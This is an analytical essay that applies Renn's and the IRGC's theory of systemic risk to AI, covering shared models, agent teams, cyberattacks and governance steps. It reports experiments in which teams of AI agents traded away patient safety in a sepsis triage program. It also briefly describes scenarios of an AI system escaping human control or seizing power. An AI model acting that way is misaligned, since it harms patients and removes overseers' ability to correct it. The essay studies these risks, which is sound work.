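# Renn and the IRGC on governing systemic risk, applied to AI

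## What Renn and the IRGC mean by systemic risk

Systemic risk, as the German sociologist Ortwin Renn and the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC) use the term, is the risk that a disturbance spreads through connected systems and pushes them into a much worse state. For example, a bank fails, the banks that lent to it fail, and companies that never dealt with the first bank can no longer borrow. The term comes from economics, where it still mostly refers to financial crises. Renn and others developed the concept without AI in mind, applying it to climate change, pandemics, collapsing fisheries and cybersecurity. They argued that these dangers share a structure that ordinary risk management handles badly.

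Renn was scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam for years. He developed much of the theory there with the economist Carlo Jaeger and Klaus Lucas, an emeritus professor of thermodynamics whose background explains why the theory draws so heavily on physics. Pia-Johanna Schweizer, who led the institute's research group on systemic risks, has written mainly on how to govern them. The IRGC is a center at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Its sister foundation began in 2003 through a Swiss government initiative.

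The IRGC's main text on systemic risk is its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018). Renn led the project with Marie-Valentine Florin but did not write the report, which is by Florin, Anjali Nursimulu and Benjamin Trump. EPFL's catalogue record credits only Florin and Nursimulu (2018). More than 40 experts took part, including Lucas, Schweizer and Jaeger. The guidelines cite Renn for the key properties of systemic risk, but the IRGC says it does not aim to build a theory. It offers organizations a seven-step process, and the theory is in the papers by Renn and his colleagues.

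The guidelines contrast systemic risks with conventional and emerging ones. A conventional risk is familiar and bounded, and people can estimate its probability and damage well enough for standard rules and insurance to work. The IRGC's examples are bicycle theft, salmonella, car accidents and obesity. Renn (2016), in *Systemic Risks*, gives the example of a school fire. Sprinklers and drills make deaths unlikely, insurance covers most of the cost, and the children miss a few days of lessons. Societies have become good at managing such risks, and fatal accidents at work in Germany fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. An emerging risk is either new or an old risk in new conditions, such as malaria spreading to higher latitudes. Nobody yet knows its causes and probabilities well, so the IRGC advises early detection and a readiness to revise decisions. A systemic risk is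 distinguished by contagion, the spread of one failure to the rest of the system, and here the IRGC recommends adapting or transforming the organization and the system itself. The categories overlap, since a systemic risk may at first look like an emerging one.

Most of the theory starts from the financial crisis of 2008. A debt-fuelled bubble in American housing collapsed, credit problems spread across institutions and markets, and the most serious global recession since the Second World War followed. The IRGC quotes the British Academy's reply to Queen Elizabeth II, who had asked why nobody foresaw the crisis. The Academy explained that people had been doing their own jobs properly, and often well, and that each risk had looked small, perhaps rightly, while the risk to the system as a whole was vast.

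The Aral Sea in Central Asia, once one of the four largest lakes in the world, declined more slowly. From the 1960s, irrigation projects for cotton and wheat diverted the two main rivers that fed it. By 2007 it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, and by 2014 its eastern basin was dry. The damage then spread to other systems. The exposed lake bed became a salt desert full of pesticide residues, and dust storms from it harmed people's health across the region. The IRGC draws the lesson that the lake crossed a threshold and could not return to its original state. Ecologists call this a regime shift, a move from one stable state to another that is often hard to reverse.

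A banking system and a lake with its farms and towns are both complex adaptive systems. Their many parts interact and adjust to one another, so the whole behaves in ways the parts alone do not explain. Some feedback loops in such a system dampen a disturbance and keep the system in its current state, while others amplify the disturbance. Systemic risk arises when the amplifying loops outweigh the dampening ones.

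### The five properties

Renn and his co-authors characterize systemic risks by listing their properties. Schweizer and Renn list five in *Governance of Systemic Risks for Disaster Prevention and Mitigation* (2019).

The first is complex causation. Many causes act together and effects feed back on their causes, so analysts cannot trace the harm to one source or extrapolate from earlier cases. Renn's example is a long chain that begins with the 2008 financial crisis. With few attractive investments left, investors speculated in food, and rice and corn prices rose. Poor countries went further into debt to feed their people, many West African governments stopped investing in health care, and then Ebola broke out. Renn claims only that nobody can rule out a link between the crisis and the outbreak. That is fair, but it also shows a weakness of arguing from complexity, because a link that runs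 through so many causes is just as hard to confirm.

The second property is reach across borders and sectors. The harm often spreads as a cascade, in which each failure helps to cause the next. BSE, or mad cow disease, began as a problem for British farmers, then hit the animal feed industry, the national economy and politics. In Renn's account, people refused British beef even though the evidence showed little danger to their health, so the secondary damage had little to do with the size of the original hazard.

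The third is nonlinearity, which means that damage is out of proportion to its cause. A system can look stable for a long time before it reaches a tipping point, beyond which a small further change moves it into a different state. Scientists struggle to locate tipping points in advance.

Fourth, the effects are stochastic, meaning that chance helps decide the outcome and identical causes can lead to different results. Chance also plays a part in car accidents, but an insurer can count those and obtain a fairly stable rate. At a critical moment in a financial crisis there is no such rate. In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) write of "an ill-defined variety of possible futures" where a conventional analyst would want a probability distribution.

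The fifth property is underestimation: politicians and the public do less about the risk than its stakes warrant.

Schweizer and Renn hold that most natural hazards, taken in isolation, do not meet the criteria for systemic risk, because the damage usually matches the energy released, the effects stay local and people know the hazard from experience. An earthquake becomes part of a systemic risk when it sets off a tsunami that wrecks a nuclear plant, as happened at Fukushima in 2011.

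The definition has also changed over time. Renn's 2016 list had four properties and began with "global in nature". The 2017 paper kept all four and added unknown tipping points to the third. In *Systemic Risks* (2018), Lucas, Renn and Jaeger credited the same list to the 2017 paper but replaced "global" with "transboundary". Schweizer and Juhola's *Navigating systemic risks* (2024) uses "transboundary or cross-sectoral", allows the risks to be local or regional, and changes the fifth property to a lag in policymaking. Under the later wording, regional disasters such as the Aral Sea or the failure of a national power grid can count as systemic risks, whereas the 2017 wording makes them at most related to systemic risks.

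Renn, Laubichler and colleagues give a somewhat different list in *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives*, the opening paper of a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* edited by Renn and Schweizer. They list complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and effects on systems outside the one where the risk began. They use "ambiguity" in a technical sense, to mean legitimate disagreement about what the same evidence means or about which values should decide. These are largely difficulties a decision-maker faces, whereas the earlier list mostly describes what goes on in the system. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, complain of an "inflation of definitions" but find broad agreement underneath it.

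The IRGC, drawing on Renn, gives four reasons why people underestimate these risks. First, people intuitively look for causes close to their effects in time and space, but in a complex system the cause may be far away in both. Second, everyone is responsible for only a part of the system and no one has the legitimacy to act on the whole, as the British Academy found in finance. Third, people learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point, errors have no obvious bad effects for a long time. Once the system passes the threshold, people learn the lesson too late or after too much damage. Fourth, each actor gains in the short run by leaving others to bear the burden of reducing the risk.

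### How a system tips

Renn and colleagues explain the properties by a mechanism that physicists and chemists first studied in much simpler systems. Interactions among a great many agents, which may be molecules, banks or voters, produce a pattern in the system as a whole. A few variables, the order parameters, are enough to describe this pattern, which in turn constrains the agents. Whether the pattern stays stable depends on slowly changing conditions in the surroundings, the control parameters. Once these pass a critical value, the old pattern breaks down and the system becomes extremely sensitive to small random events. Feedback amplifies some of those events until a new pattern forms. The point at which several futures become possible is called a bifurcation. Lucas and colleagues use the laser as their model case. The energy supply is the control parameter, and the single light wave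 that comes to dominate the others is the order parameter.

In the financial version, a few figures such as interest rates and inflation describe the system well in calm years. Renn and colleagues name three slow changes that helped cause the crisis. Globalization tightened the links between institutions and left national regulators dependent on world markets, private debt grew, and rising inequality within countries increased demand for credit. They see no comparable evidence that public debt contributed. By 2008 the system had reached a bifurcation, a point where it could go more than one way, and the rapid dealings that ended in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers helped decide which way it went.

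A small equation makes the tipping visible. It is an illustration and comes from neither Renn nor the IRGC:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x measures how badly a system is running, and r is a slow outside pressure, such as debt. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes, so the system is at rest wherever the right-hand side is zero. When r = 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 (normal) and 1 (bad) are stable, so the system returns to them after a small nudge. The state at 0 is unstable, and x rises to 1 if it starts just above 0 or falls to −1 if it starts just below. The table shows how these three values change as r increases.

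| Pressure r | Normal state | Divide | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 1.16 |

Someone watching only x would see it worsen mildly, from −1 to −0.63, but the distance to the divide has shrunk from 1 to about 0.11, so a shock about a ninth as large can now push the system over. The system also recovers from small nudges about ten times more slowly than it did at the start, which is one of the early-warning signals researchers look for. The normal state and the divide meet and vanish where 1 − 3x² = 0, which gives x = −1/√3 and r = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Just beyond that value of r, only the bad state is left, and x jumps to about 1.16.

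Lowering the pressure slightly does not undo the jump. At r = 0.38 the system now sits at 1.15, and even at r = 0 it only falls to 1. The pressure would have to fall below −0.385 for the bad state to disappear. This path dependence is called hysteresis, and Liu and Renn include it among the key properties. The IRGC makes the same point with a picture of a ball in one of two cups. A shock can knock the ball over the rim, or the cup can flatten until the ball rolls out.

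The equation has no random term. With random shocks added, the system may jump before r reaches 0.385, at an unpredictable time, but it can still jump to only one state. In the 2017 account, chance also affects which state the system moves to. A related equation, dx/dt = rx − x³, shows how that can happen. When r rises above zero, the resting state at 0 becomes unstable, two new ones appear at √r and −√r, and a tiny disturbance determines which of them the system moves to.

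Lucas and colleagues argue that the broad patterns of tipping hardly depend on what the agents are, and that lasers, epidemics and divided electorates therefore behave alike as wholes. They acknowledge that no theory supplies the laws by which people act, so modelers must assume them, and the resulting models produce scenarios rather than forecasts. Renn and colleagues add that people act on beliefs and talk to one another, and that it is far from clear how to put language into such a model. The tipping mechanism is best taken as a guide to what to look for, namely slow pressures, amplifying feedback and shrinking margins. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a given system actually has a tipping point.

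### Difficulties with the definition

In 2017, Renn and colleagues sharply criticized earlier definitions of systemic risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had in 2003 called a risk systemic if it affects the systems on which society depends, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Renn and colleagues found no plausible way to decide how large the impact must be, how large the society, or how deep the dependence. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, writing about banking, had also in 2003 defined systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system, shown by correlated movement in most or all of its parts. Renn and colleagues considered this far too broad, because it covers the death of an animal, the bankruptcy of one firm and the lighting of a match.

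Yet only a year earlier, Renn had called the Kaufman–Scott definition "robust enough" for much broader systems, and the IRGC quotes it with approval. Schweizer and Juhola build on both definitions in 2024, and Liu and Renn treat both as milestones. This looks inconsistent, but the best reply is that each definition supplies what the other lacks. Kaufman and Scott require the breakdown of a whole system, which the OECD's wording omits, while the OECD requires that society depend on the system, which rules out the match. Lucas and colleagues had already made this correction in 2018 by restricting the definition to systems that provide vital services, which excluded the collapse of a car or a sewing machine.

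The repaired definition still doesn't specify how much dependence makes a risk systemic. Renn and colleagues would answer that such a concept rests on clear examples and family resemblance, and that research needs no single standard definition. That is reasonable for research but harder for a regulator, who has to decide whether a particular case counts. They recognize this difficulty, and report that the economist John Taylor used the lack of an operational definition to cast doubt on intervention in financial markets, while Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, took the opposite side.

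Their own 2017 definition has a different problem because it makes systemic risk depend on each agent's beliefs and values. Agents face a systemic risk if they believe that a global bifurcation could lead to futures they deem catastrophic, meaning futures they would not accept in exchange for any amount of some other good. One person would give up the coral reefs for enough economic growth and another would not, and neither is irrational or ill-informed. The possible loss of the reefs can therefore be a systemic risk for the second person but not for the first. Read literally, the definition also implies that bankers who saw no possibility of catastrophe in 2006 faced no systemic risk, which contradicts the claim that people underestimate such risks.

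Separating facts from values can save the account. Whether a system has alternative states, where its thresholds lie and how tightly its parts connect are questions of fact, even when nobody knows the answers. "Believe" should then be read as "would believe on good evidence". Whether a possible state is catastrophic is still a value judgment, but every risk involves one, since Schweizer and Renn define risk as a situation in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Lucas and colleagues partly make this separation. They note that the fall of a dictatorship may be a systemic risk for some and an opportunity for others, then set evaluation aside to study the dynamics. People may still disagree about values, but this reading treats their disagreement as a case of ambiguity, which those who govern the risk have to settle openly.

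Another reason underestimation fits poorly in the list is that it describes the observers. If governments took a systemic risk fully seriously and spent accordingly, the risk would lose the fifth property but might still have a tipping point. Schweizer and Renn even concede that the public knows many systemic risks well and considers them highly relevant, but that very little happens. The later wording, a lag in policymaking, is therefore more accurate. There is still a case for keeping the property, because most of the IRGC's reasons for it follow from the structure of the system. Long stretches of reassuring feedback, scattered responsibility and the temptation to let others pay would mislead even well-informed people. Underestimation works better as a prediction about how institutions will respond to a risk with the other four properties than as a test of whether the risk is systemic.

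## Which AI risks fit that description

Renn, Schweizer and the IRGC have written about digital technology for years, but little about AI as a systemic risk. Liu and Renn come closest, in one sentence that lists AI, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as systems where a disruption could cascade. Renn, Schweizer and their colleague Grischa Beier published a paper on digitalization in 2021. According to their institute's summary, IASS's *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development* (2021), digital services can lock societies into paths that are hard to reverse unless people notice the problem early. In *New Challenges for Risk Governance*, Renn (2025) listed the pandemic, climate change, wars, food, inflation and energy prices as crises that now amplify one another, but did not include AI.

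In July 2018, the year it published its guidelines on systemic risk, the IRGC brought 30 specialists together near Zurich to discuss algorithms. Their discussions led to *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018), which lists risks such as inaccurate results, discrimination, lost human oversight and manipulation. Most of these can arise from one algorithm applied to many people. In one example, a system that looks for terrorist couriers in phone data has a false-alarm rate of only 0.008%, but across 55 million records it wrongly flags about 4,400 people. That harm is serious, but it grows in proportion to the number of records, and no false alarm causes another. The IRGC came closer to its concept of systemic risk in *Governance Of and By Digital Technology* (2020), which discusses the danger that algorithms will take decision-making abilities away from societies or make their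 decisions worse.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) go further in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, which examines how AI might create systemic risk in finance. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability. But neither Renn nor the IRGC has tested the four cases below. The table applies Schweizer and Renn's five properties to them, and the reasons follow.

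| Case | Complex causation | Reach and cascades | Nonlinearity | Chance | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many institutions, one model | Weak | Wide reach, cascade possible | Partly | Partly | Likely |
| Groups of AI agents | Holds in experiments | Not shown | Partly | Holds in experiments | Likely |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Weak | Wide reach, cascade not shown | Not shown | Weak | Partly |
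| Sudden catastrophe from one model or user | Fails | Holds | Partly | Holds | Disputed |

### Many institutions relying on one model

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to decide which patients need treatment first, and each hospital's model has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether the hospitals use ten unrelated models or share one. But the probability that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ if the failures are independent, and 1% if the hospitals share a model. A hospital whose model fails can send its patients to the other nine, but if all ten fail there is nowhere nearby to send them, so the harm is probably much more than ten times as large.

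The shared model also produces a more reassuring safety record. With independent models, the chance that at least one hospital fails in a given year is 9.6%, so the region sees a failure about once a decade and can learn from it. Ten years pass without any failure about 37% of the time. With a shared model, the yearly chance is 1%, and about 90% of ten-year periods have no failure. This fits the IRGC's explanation that people underestimate systemic risks because they learn by trial and error, since here the errors stay hidden. Joint failures are also too rare to yield a reliable rate, which makes the risk hard to insure.

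The fit is weaker on causation. The ten hospitals fail from one traceable cause, and no hospital's failure brings down another. Kaufman and Scott's definition would cover this because it is based on correlated movement among the parts, but a shock that hits every hospital at once has not spread in Renn and the IRGC's sense. The failure would spread if the diverted patients overwhelmed hospitals elsewhere that used a different model. Dependence could also build slowly, for example if hospitals let go of the staff who know how to work without the model. It is unknown whether any real health system has a tipping point of this kind.

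Buying AI models from several companies protects against an outage at one of them, but less well against wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that the more accurate ones agreed more on their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

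If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were about as reliable as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

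*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from different companies and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how much the models share mistakes, because the researchers measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence, because the models could have chosen different wrong answers. Even so, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the baseline, since many models will get hard questions wrong.

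The hospitals have reason to care why their models fail together, because the cause affects whether a new supplier would help. A differently trained model might help if the failures come from shared training data, but a new supplier won't help much if the cases are hard. The hospitals can't identify the cause by counting suppliers, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave.

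### Groups of AI agents

Systemic risk is supposed to arise from interaction. Experiments with AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) can isolate the effect of interaction by giving the same task to one agent and to a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. They ran every agent in a team on the same model and repeated each set-up about 30 times.

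In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, so the program's decisions reveal which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

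Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But when the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a single agent's good behavior nor a team's behavior on another task reliably predicted how a team would behave.

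Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's average advantage across models shrank from 24 points to 4. The British Academy had given a similar explanation of the financial crisis, in which people did their own jobs properly but nobody watched the whole system. The study's evidence has weaknesses, though. The AI model that labeled the behaviors was given each run's outcome beforehand, and on the recommender task the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was putting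 one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements.

The agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve. They built 77 scenarios in which the users competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget, clinic appointments, a group order or a place in a queue for merging code. They compared the teams with a single coordinating agent that served all the users.

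With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in about a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its working context. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

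More interaction made things worse only in some cases, and better rules sometimes removed the problem. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other successfully booked 81% of urgent patients, compared with 70% for those that could. With stricter booking instructions, the messaging team reached 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of the gap depend on the model, the setting and the remedy.

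Two further experiments come closer to the mechanism Renn describes, in which the pattern of the whole cannot be inferred from the parts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked groups of 50 GPT agents to choose between roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided jobs between two services. In some groups all the agents received the same numbers, and in others each agent received a different number. In two of the models tested,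 the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but the groups with a shared input left much more capacity unused. This difference could not be detected from how often a typical agent chose each service.

The experiments therefore show complex causation in the laboratory. Chance also plays a part, since repeated runs of the same set-up end differently. None of the experiments shows a tipping point. Participation falls steeply in larger teams, but those teams also faced different scenarios, so team size alone may not explain the drop. The damage also stayed inside each experiment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses constructed scenarios to describe how trouble might emerge among AI systems in an electricity grid or a welfare administration. Agent groups may be the best candidate for a new systemic risk, but so far the evidence supports only the first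 part of the chain, in which interaction leads to a bad result for the group.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Renn and his colleagues often cite cybersecurity as a systemic risk. Liu and Renn's reason is that malware circulates among possible targets until it gets past one firewall, and the breached target is then used to attack others. The question is how far the attacks of autumn 2026 worked this way.

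Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is a conventional risk at high volume, since the methods are familiar, the defenses are known, and there are enough incidents to count. But the rate is changing too quickly for insurers to rely on last year's figures, so for now the attacks also resemble what the IRGC calls an emerging risk, an existing risk under new conditions.

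A high volume of break-ins can still become a systemic risk if each one leads to others, for instance because the attackers steal passwords that work elsewhere. Suppose each break-in leads on average to R more. If R is below 1, a thousand initial break-ins lead to 1,000/(1 − R) in total, which is 1,250 when R is 0.2, 2,000 when it is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until attackers run short of vulnerable targets. This is a standard calculation for chain reactions and comes from neither Renn nor the NCSC.

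At any given R, doubling the number of initial attacks only doubles the damage. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the damage by five, and a small increase near 1 can change the outcome completely. AI could increase the number of initial attacks by making them cheaper. It could also raise R by making attacks faster, which would leave defenders less time to shut out an intruder before it moves on. The NCSC's remarks are mainly about the number of attacks and do not establish how large R is. To show that the risk had become systemic, investigators would need to trace how often one breach led to another and whether the failures went on to disrupt services such as hospitals or power supply.

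The risk was partly underestimated. Security agencies issued public warnings, but many organizations had not adopted defenses that were already available. An organization that saves money on security also leaves part of the cost to others, which is one reason the IRGC expects too little action.

### Catastrophe from one model or one user

Some of the gravest AI risks can arise without a network of institutions or agents. One person might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or one very capable system might escape human control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. A risk is decisive if the catastrophe comes as an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people. It is accumulative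 if many smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until a shock it could otherwise have survived brings it down.

Accumulative risk closely matches Renn's mechanism of slow pressures, amplifying feedback and a shrinking margin. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption converge and destabilize society. The IRGC's worry about algorithms that erode a society's ability to make decisions also fits this mechanism. The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but researchers would still have to measure whether these harms reinforce one another.

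Decisive risk fits the description badly, even though it has several of the five properties. The damage would cross every border and be far larger than the first error, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. People who disagree about how likely it is also disagree about whether governments underestimate it. But the event depends on what one AI system can do and can be explained without many interacting parts. Counting properties would therefore be misleading. Complex causation matters more than the others because it distinguishes a risk that a system produces from one that strikes the system from outside.

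Whether a biological weapon poses a systemic risk depends partly on whether it is contagious. Renn treats pandemics as systemic risks, and a contagious pathogen would spread through travel, overload hospitals and disrupt supply chains regardless of who released it. Anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person, could kill many people without causing these wider disruptions. Like the earthquake in Schweizer and Renn's account, the misuse of a model can be a simple cause with systemic consequences. Safeguards on the model can help prevent misuse, and preparing hospitals and supply chains can limit the consequences.

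"Loss of control" could also happen in more than one way. A single system might seize power suddenly, or thousands of organizations might hand over decisions one at a time, each for sensible reasons, until people could no longer take them back. Only the gradual version has the structure of a systemic risk, so analysts have to classify risks by how the harm arises rather than by topic.

### Whether the concept still distinguishes anything

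Later scholars have drawn the boundary more widely. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider the IRGC's guidelines a valuable starting point but want to describe the risks of AI precisely before applying them. They distinguish four levels:

- **Single model:** many services depend on one model, so that its bias enters hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
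- **Multiple models:** several models fail in step, as when trading systems trained on similar data all react to market stress in the same way.
- **Model and platform:** a large platform amplifies what a model does. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X.
- **Model and institution:** an institution builds a model into its decisions, as when police use predictions that reflect past bias to decide where to patrol.

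The levels help locate where AI connects to the rest of society, but they do not by themselves show that a failure will spread. Biased patrols can create a feedback loop, because officers record more crime where they patrol more, and the new records then seem to justify the patrols. The Grok case was large and fast, but it is less clear what further failures it caused. Hacker and colleagues therefore also consider the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it can be reversed, and complexity, which includes cascades and is the criterion closest to Renn's account.

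*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is wider still. This literature review covers 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents, and lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage, concentrated power, warfare and harm to animals. It is hard to think of a large AI harm that falls outside them.

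This breadth follows from the method. Uuk and colleagues use "systemic risk" in the AI Act's sense of large-scale harm to society, so "systemic" means little more than "large". They acknowledge that finance uses the term differently. Their search terms included "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", so they collected papers whose authors may never have thought about contagion. They also aimed to describe the literature without judging how plausible each risk is. The result is a good checklist of what scholars worry about, but it cannot show that the 13 categories share a structure.

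Renn's narrower sense can still separate cases, but it needs a limit, because almost any large harm eventually affects other systems. One way to set it is to ask whether cutting the links between the parts would greatly reduce the harm, even if each part stayed just as likely to fail. Renn does not propose this test. It follows from the emphasis on contagion but is somewhat wider, since it also counts dependence on a common supplier as a link. For the ten hospitals, replacing the shared model with independent ones leaves the expected number of failures at 0.1 but almost eliminates the chance that all ten fail together. For the cyberattacks, stopping all onward spread would prevent a fifth of the break-ins if R is 0.2 and nine-tenths if R is 0.9. For the agents that divided jobs between two services, giving each agent a different number improved the result without improving any agent.

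Cutting links would do much less to reduce the danger from a single AI system that could overwhelm human defenses, unless the system needed those links to copy itself or to act. Calling that danger systemic would draw attention to the connections around the system, when the first task is to make sure nobody builds or releases it without being able to control it.

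## How the IRGC would govern systemic risks, and what that means for AI

The IRGC wrote its 2018 guidelines for managers and policymakers whose organizations depend on systems they do not control. Such an organization can try to keep the system from tipping into a worse state, or help it move to a better one. The process has seven steps:

1. Explore the system, its boundaries and how it is changing.
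2. Develop scenarios.
3. Set goals and decide how much risk and uncertainty to tolerate.
4. Develop strategies together with others in the system.
5. Deal with unexpected barriers and sudden shifts.
6. Decide, test and implement.
7. Monitor, learn, review and adapt.

The order of the steps is flexible, and the IRGC expects organizations to return to earlier ones as they learn. A coordinator, whom the IRGC calls the navigator, keeps the process going, brings in outside experts, gets departments to share what they know and makes clear who answers for which risk. The organization's leaders make the decisions. The IRGC admits that leaving decisions to them has a drawback, because they may spend too little on a future danger or assume that it will arrive only after they have left.

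### The seven steps in a health service

The guidelines are not about AI, so this example and its numbers are made up. A national health service uses one company's AI model in all its hospitals to decide which patients need treatment first. Each day, 1,000 new patients arrive for assessment. Staff can assess 1,100 a day with the model, but only 600 without it.

In Step 1, the service maps what its hospitals depend on, including the AI company, the data center that runs the model and the ambulances that move patients. The IRGC warns that any boundary around a system is artificial, and a map of the hospitals alone would leave out the ambulances. The service also looks for slow changes. The most dangerous one here is that experienced staff retire and new staff only ever work with the model, so the figure of 600 gradually falls. Nobody notices, because staff still assess all 1,000 patients every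 day while the model is running. Longer recoveries from brief outages may be a warning sign, but the IRGC cautions that such signals appear only once a shift has begun, which may be too late.

Step 2 is to write scenarios, much as regulators test how banks would cope with financial shocks. The aim is to find weak points rather than estimate probabilities. Suppose the model is down for three days. The hospitals fall 400 patients behind each day, so 1,200 are waiting when the model returns. Staff then have spare capacity for 100 a day and need 12 days to catch up. If fading skills have cut the number of patients staff can handle without the model from 600 a day to 300, the backlog is 2,100 and takes 21 days to clear. The service would also consider a less likely but worse case, in which the model keeps running, ranks some seriously ill patients too low, and nobody notices for weeks.

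In Step 3, the board decides what it can tolerate. If it wants to clear the backlog from a three-day outage within a week, at 100 patients a day, the backlog can be no more than 700, or about 233 for each day of the outage. Staff would therefore have to manage about 767 patients a day without the model.

In Step 4, the service works with its staff, the AI company and other organizations to decide how to close the gap. The IRGC recommends backup systems, and "firewalls or security breaks" that split up a network before a failure has spread through it. The backup could be a written procedure that staff regularly practice without the model. The firewall could be a rule that every new version of the model goes to five hospitals first, while the others keep the old version for two weeks. If an update is faulty and the fault shows up in that time, it affects only those five hospitals.

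The service could also give half the hospitals a model from another company. If one model fails, half the hospitals can still assess 550 patients a day and the other half 300. The total of 850 is above the target, but the service can reach it only if patients can move to hospitals with room. If they can't, the affected hospitals fall behind by 200 patients a day during the outage and then catch up by only 50 a day, so they again need 12 days to recover from a three-day outage. Moving patients can also spread the overload, so each hospital needs a limit on how many it must accept. The hospitals still need the fallback even with a second supplier, because different models often make the same mistakes.

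Step 5 deals with whatever the plan overlooked. The IRGC lists barriers such as bad incentives, regulators who serve the industry they regulate, and information that only one party has. The health service might find that its second supplier's product runs on the same underlying model as the first supplier's, or that its contract forbids hospitals from delaying updates.

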